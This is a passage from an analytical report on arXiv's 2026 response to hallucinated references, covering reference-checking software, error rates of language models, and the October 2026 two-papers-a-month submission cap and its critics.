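This is a strong argument against using software that recognises AI prose, because each new model writes a little differently. It applies less to reference checking, because whether a paper exists does not depend on which chatbot cited it, and a better language model cannot create an entry in Crossref. Most false alarms come from poorly extracted references and incomplete databases, and these problems shrink or at least stay the same over time.

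Reference checkers still need maintenance, and they can be fooled. Crossref lowered its limits on searches in July 2026, and any service that relied on faster access would have had to adapt. Cheaters could also post worthless documents online so that their citations point to something that exists. Tay warns that if catalogues such as OpenAlex take in false records, a checker will accept references to those records.

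arXiv has one advantage over most publishers. Authors who write in LaTeX, the usual system in mathematics and physics, generally submit the source files, so a checker could read the bibliography as text without having to recover it from a PDF. In Li and colleagues' test, CiteTracer wrongly flagged 6.8% of real references in PDFs but only 3.3% when it had structured bibliography files. arXiv would still have to do the testing Sigurðsson describes, on its own papers, since the published error rates differ too much to be a reliable guide. It could begin by running a checker for a few months without acting on the results.

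### Can a check replace the ban?

Kovanovic presents automated checking as an alternative to harsh sanctions. It would also be better at removing false references, because a ban can only discourage people from submitting them, and moderators now have to notice each one themselves.

But Dietterich's argument for the ban is about trust in the rest of the paper. If arXiv's software flags three false references and the author deletes them, the paper will look careful even though nobody has rechecked the proof or the data. Moderators would also lose a useful sign that the author was careless.

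If arXiv kept the check secret to catch people, it would still lose this evidence before long. *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes a free program that checks a paper in seconds on an ordinary laptop, offline. The program missed 15 of the 33 bad references in Badalova and Mayr's test, but a paper mill could run several such programs before submitting. A secret check would mainly catch people who did not think to do this, including honest authors whose reference lists a chatbot had corrupted at the last minute.

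arXiv could instead combine the two. It could show authors the flagged references when they upload a paper and ask them to correct or confirm each one, while keeping a record of the original list for the moderator. A paper that arrived with fifteen non-existent sources would then get a closer look even if the final version had none. An author who confirmed a source that did not exist, after a specific warning about it, would have no good excuse. That would be stronger evidence for a ban than arXiv usually has now, and it would make a ban for a single overlooked entry much less likely.

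Automated checking would also ease Richardson's worry about enforcement. If software found most of the false references, arXiv could deter authors just as well with a shorter ban. But Li and colleagues warn that wrong verdicts could damage authors' reputations, and say people should verify every flag before an editor acts on it.

### Miller's prediction

In June 2026 Jim Miller predicted that hallucinated references would disappear within a few years, and perhaps within months. If he is right, a reference checker built by arXiv would soon be unnecessary.

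The prediction of months has not held up for models that write references from memory. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (September 2026) found that 55.4% of 24,518 responses to requests for references were fabricated. For the five models first released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%, and only 31.8% of their responses were correct in every detail.

Language models invent far fewer references when they are given real papers to cite. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest fabrication rate in Naser's test, at 56.8%. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) gave the same model a list of papers to choose from, and only 0.36% of its citations referred to something not on the list. No model in that experiment exceeded 1.2% in the first round. According to Tay, academic search tools such as Consensus and Undermind typically label every paper they retrieve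 and let the language model cite only by label. Ordinary code then compares the labels in the answer with the list, and the model has to try again if one does not match. Neither Consensus nor Undermind invented any of the 100 references Tay checked.

General chatbots with web search fall in between. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 1–2% of citations were hallucinated. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested somewhat older systems and found that 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited didn't work and had no copy in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. Some of these were probably real pages that nobody had archived. "Deep research" agents, which carry out many searches to write a long report, did worse on average than chatbots that searched once.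 Google's agent had the highest rate, at 13.3%, and OpenAI's had a rate of 3.5%.

Rao and colleagues then gave three models a small program for testing links and let them correct their own answers. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, ran the same program but kept proposing links that the program had already flagged.

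Even a 1% rate matters when a paper has 40 references. By the same arithmetic as for false alarms, an author who took all 40 from such a tool without checking them would have a 33% chance of citing at least one paper that does not exist. At a rate of 0.36%, the chance would be about 13%.

Published papers don't yet show a decline in hallucinated references. Denny and colleagues confirmed three in the 2025 proceedings of the main American conference on computing education and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. But researchers wrote the 2026 papers in 2025, so the increase is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026.

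Miller may well be right about the next few years, because developers already know how to stop a system from citing papers it has not found. But authors would have to use such systems, and many will keep using whatever chatbot is free or built into their word processor. The ban would still matter if references improved, because leftover chatbot remarks and placeholder data also trigger it, but it would probably affect far fewer people.

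### Real papers cited for the wrong claims

Even a perfect reference checker would miss a real paper cited for a claim it does not support, which Miller considers the worse fault. Tay describes two ways a search tool can produce this error. The model may take a statement from one retrieved paper and attach the label of another, which further checks can catch. Or it may cite the right paper but overstate its findings, such as by turning a result about one group of patients into a general rule. The label is valid in both cases, so code that compares labels catches neither error.

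People made this mistake long before chatbots. Denny and colleagues mention a 2021 study of computing education which found that authors did not always accurately represent the conclusions of the papers they cited. Some newer tools try to detect it. SemanticCite, for example, checks a claim against the full text of the cited paper and classifies the claim as supported, partly supported, unsupported or uncertain. But publishers often keep the full text behind a paywall, and specialists might dispute the tool's classifications. A moderator could use the result as a reason to read more closely, but hardly as conclusive evidence.

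Automatic checking could even make these errors more common. Some programs, including RefChecker, also suggest corrections. An author in a hurry may replace a hallucinated reference with the closest real title without reading that paper. The new reference would pass any check that the paper exists, and only someone who read the paper would discover that it does not support the claim.

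## The submission cap of October 2026 and what followed the ban

On 1 October 2026, after a record month for submissions, arXiv limited every submitter to two new papers a month, whether or not they had ever broken a rule. The ban and checking software would not stop someone from submitting a paper that passed every reference check but had nothing new in it, and a moderator would still have to deal with that paper.

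### Submissions after May

arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced the cap on arXiv's blog and compared that total with those of September 2016 and September 2024. Adding the figure that Data & Society gave for September 2025 shows how recent much of the growth is.

| Month | Submissions | Average yearly growth since the row above |
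|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | 10% |
| September 2025 | about 26,000 | 26% |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | 55% |

Submissions took eight years to double after 2016, then almost doubled again in the next two. Cutts (2026) reports in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually* that arXiv received 17,271 papers in November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released. The monthly total has since risen by about 23,000 in less than four years, more than it rose in the previous 31 years. The September submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, or one for every four or five papers.

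Submissions grew fastest in cs.AI, the artificial intelligence category within computer science, where they rose more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026 while other categories roughly doubled. 闻乐 (2026), covering arXiv's post for the Chinese technology site QbitAI, and Avasthi (2026), an advocate of open science, give the sixfold figure for cs.AI alone. Gault, in 404 Media, applied it to all of computer science, which can't be right. arXiv's other sections received about 13,000 papers in September 2025. If they received at least as many in September 2026, computer science received at most about 27,400 that month, and a sixfold rise would mean it had received fewer than 4,600 in September 2024. But it was already averaging about 5,000 a month in 2021.

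### How the cap works

The limit applies to whoever submits the paper and covers all arXiv categories combined. A paper with five authors counts only toward the submitter's limit of two per month. Rejected papers count too, because a moderator has already spent time on them. arXiv makes no exceptions for conference deadlines or backlogs of finished work, and advises submitters to plan ahead, according to 闻乐.

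telescoper (2026), an astrophysics blogger, wondered whether new versions of existing papers would count. They do not, although after the fifth version an author may replace a paper only once a week. arXiv can also ask a particular author to submit less often than the general limit allows.

theHigherGeometer (2026), summarising the rules on the social network Mathstodon, noted that an older limit of three active submissions at a time had been in place since 2024. arXiv has kept it. If "active" means awaiting a decision, the older limit now matters mainly when moderation is slow. An author whose two October papers were still on hold in November could submit only one more until arXiv had dealt with one of them.

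Papers that the submitter deletes before arXiv announces them do not count toward the cap, which is fair to someone who spots a mistake. Read literally, though, the rule also lets an author who learns that a weak paper is on hold delete it and submit another in its place, even if a moderator has already spent time on the first.

### Why arXiv limited everyone

Boboris explains that moderators could once easily recognise the limit to how many papers one person could produce independently, and they restricted people who were well above it. With AI tools, nobody is sure where that limit lies. In February, Nature reported that Raphael Wimmer, a human-computer interaction researcher, had used an AI tool called Prism to write up an experiment that never took place. 闻乐 reports that this took 54 seconds. At that speed, one person could produce more than 60 papers an hour.

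arXiv still permits authors to use AI if they disclose it and the research meets its standards, but says that many submissions do not. It complained of "thin papers of narrow scope", of dense papers written by AI, and of "salami papers", in which researchers slice one study into several articles. An author who split a study into three used to be able to submit all three papers at once. Under the cap, the third has to wait until the next month unless a co-author submits it, so there is more reason to write one substantial paper.

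By October, Dietterich was chairing arXiv's Editorial Advisory Council. He complained that a small proportion of authors took up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. Good papers wait while moderators deal with bad ones, and he called this "unfair to authors who continue to submit quality papers".

Gault reported that moderators had previously decided for themselves when to limit someone's submissions. A fixed cap is cruder, but it spares them that decision. It is also less open to the bias that Justin Angel expected in the ban, because software can count an account's submissions regardless of whose account it is.

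### What the ban leaves to the cap

The two rules require very different kinds of work from arXiv and affect different people.

| | The ban | The cap |
|---|---|---|
| Who it affects | Authors who submitted unchecked LLM output | Anyone with more than two papers to submit in a month |
| What arXiv must establish | Incontrovertible evidence, which the section chair confirms | The number of papers the person has submitted |
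| Co-authors | Liable by default | Keep their own two places |
| Consequence | No submissions for a year, possibly followed by a peer-review requirement | The next paper waits until the following month |

Suppose a researcher has an AI agent test a well-known image classifier on a slightly different set of photographs and write up the result. The researcher repeats the calculations, reads every cited paper and discloses the use of AI. The finding is true but interests almost no one. Because the paper contains nothing hallucinated and the researcher has checked all of it, arXiv has no grounds to ban the researcher.

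A moderator can decline the paper for lack of novelty, but the researcher can change the photographs and try again. Before October, someone could submit twenty variations in a month unless a moderator stepped in. The cap reduces that to two a month. Unlike the ban, it also limits papers whose lack of substance is hard to prove.

The cap does little to discourage people who have only worthless papers, because they give up nothing by submitting two every month. A productive researcher with two good papers and a thin one will probably hold back the thin one or merge it into another.

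Groups can also stay within the cap by dividing submissions among their members. Five colleagues who put all their names on every paper can submit ten a month between them. The ban is stricter, because one hallucinated reference in any of the ten papers could get all five banned, but it doesn't affect a group that checks its references.

### Avasthi's case against the cap

Prachee Avasthi published her objections the day after the announcement. She disclosed that she had "ranted" to Claude, had it organise her ideas into a post, and then revised the draft where she disagreed. She accepts that arXiv's volunteers are under real pressure, but thinks arXiv is slowing science down to suit an old workflow. Researchers who use AI and laboratory automation can now move from one question to the next in days. She argues that if arXiv limits submissions to what its volunteers have time to handle, the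 public record will fall further and further behind the research.

She also uses Dietterich's explanation to argue against the policy. If a small share of authors causes the problem, she says, arXiv should act against those authors. A paper mill can get around the cap by rotating its submitters, but the cap delays a laboratory that finishes three papers after two years of work, or a student posting thesis chapters.

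Avasthi is right that the cap is poorly aimed, since it limits quantity rather than quality. But it does only modest harm to the honest researchers in her examples. The laboratory's third paper waits a month at most, and not at all if a colleague submits it. A student with five chapters and no co-authors needs three calendar months to post them all. Identifying the authors who deserve stricter treatment would also take time that moderators don't have.

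Counting rejected papers toward the cap is harder to defend. A moderator's doubtful decision can use up half of an author's allowance for that month, and Avasthi expects people to withhold unusual work rather than risk it. arXiv could stop counting a paper against the cap when an appeal succeeds, which would protect those authors without helping people who submit junk.

Avasthi disagrees more fundamentally with arXiv about what a preprint server should accept. arXiv asks for work that is "complete, polished, and ready to be shared", whereas she wants researchers to share negative results, small changes of method and single figures with their data. She considers a narrow paper a problem only if there is no real work behind it. She would have software check whether the statistics can be recalculated from the deposited data and whether the methods support the claims. Papers linked to raw data,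 code and records of how the authors used AI would move quickly, and the rest would wait for closer inspection.

This would make fabricated experiments harder to submit, but it suits some fields less well, such as pure mathematics, where a researcher may have no data to deposit. The researcher with the image classifier would have complete records and would go straight through, which Avasthi might welcome and arXiv's moderators probably would not. Her system does not exist yet at arXiv, which was still only testing LLM-based moderation in October, so better software could not have replaced the cap then. Her complaint that arXiv has set no criteria for lifting the "stopgap" is fair, because the cap could stay in place for years if the tools are always nearly ready.

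### Supporters and prolific authors

Elise Cutts, who writes a science newsletter, is more sympathetic to the cap. She compares it to Slowly, an app that delays messages between penpals according to how far apart they live. She thought harder about each letter because she could not send a quick correction. She argues that publishing more papers is not the same as making scientific progress. Several journals and conferences have adopted similar limits, and the Center for Open Science went further in August 2025, when it indefinitely suspended submissions to its general preprint server.

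The comparison works for an author who chooses what to submit, but less well for one with three finished papers, who gains nothing from waiting. telescoper also thinks the cap is very clearly a response to how easy AI makes it to flood arXiv with "boilerplate papers", but expects large collaborations to get round it by having different members submit.

Jones wrote in November that the cap had intensified the debate about protecting the scientific literature from low-quality work. Times Higher Education reported that "prolific" authors said their output could be explained. High output alone is weak evidence of bad work. The head of a large laboratory may be named as an author on a paper a week that other people wrote, and the cap does not affect that person if the others submit the papers.

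### The first month under the cap

arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October, 4% more than in September. Growth over the previous year had averaged 3.7% a month, so the first month shows no obvious slowdown. One month is too short to judge the policy, since submissions also vary with the academic calendar.

If arXiv enforced the limit throughout October, at least 21,076 accounts must have submitted papers. A few hundred people sending dozens of papers each could not have produced that total, though some may have submitted papers through colleagues or extra accounts.

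The cap could be working and still make little difference to the total number of submissions. Suppose 98 of every 100 submitters send one paper a month and the other two send five each, for a total of 108. A limit of two a month would remove six of these, or 5.6%, and at 3.7% growth a month the total would return to 108 in about seven weeks. Moderators would save more than 5.6% of their time if those six papers were unusually hard to judge.

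They need a much larger reduction to keep up, because at about 1,000 papers a day they cannot clear 42,152 in a month.

### What the totals say about the ban

Submissions in September were about a third higher than in the spring, so the ban did not bring the total down. The total might have been slightly higher without the ban, but these figures cannot show that.

Submission totals are an even worse measure of hallucinated references. By August 2025, the share of arXiv papers with a few unmatched references had risen by 3.6 percentage points, according to Zhao and colleagues. At October's volume, that would be about 1,500 papers. If the ban had kept all of them off arXiv, the loss would have been smaller than the increase of 1,789 submissions between September and October. If researchers had corrected the references and submitted the papers anyway, the total would not have changed.

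Measuring the ban's effect requires the share of references that are hallucinated, before and after May 2026. A fall in that share would not be enough, because chatbots that search for sources also make fewer such errors. A comparison with a preprint server that did not introduce a ban at the same time would help to separate the two:

effect of the ban ≈ change in arXiv's share − change in the other server's share

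If arXiv's share fell by 0.10 percentage points, for example, and the other server's by 0.04, the ban might account for the 0.06-point difference. The estimate would be too low if the publicity had also made authors on the other server more careful.

The best period to study is mid-May to the end of September, because the cap may have changed which papers people chose to submit after that. Researchers would also need to include the papers arXiv rejected, as Zhao and colleagues did. Otherwise they might conclude that more authors were checking their references when moderators had only become better at stopping papers with unchecked ones.
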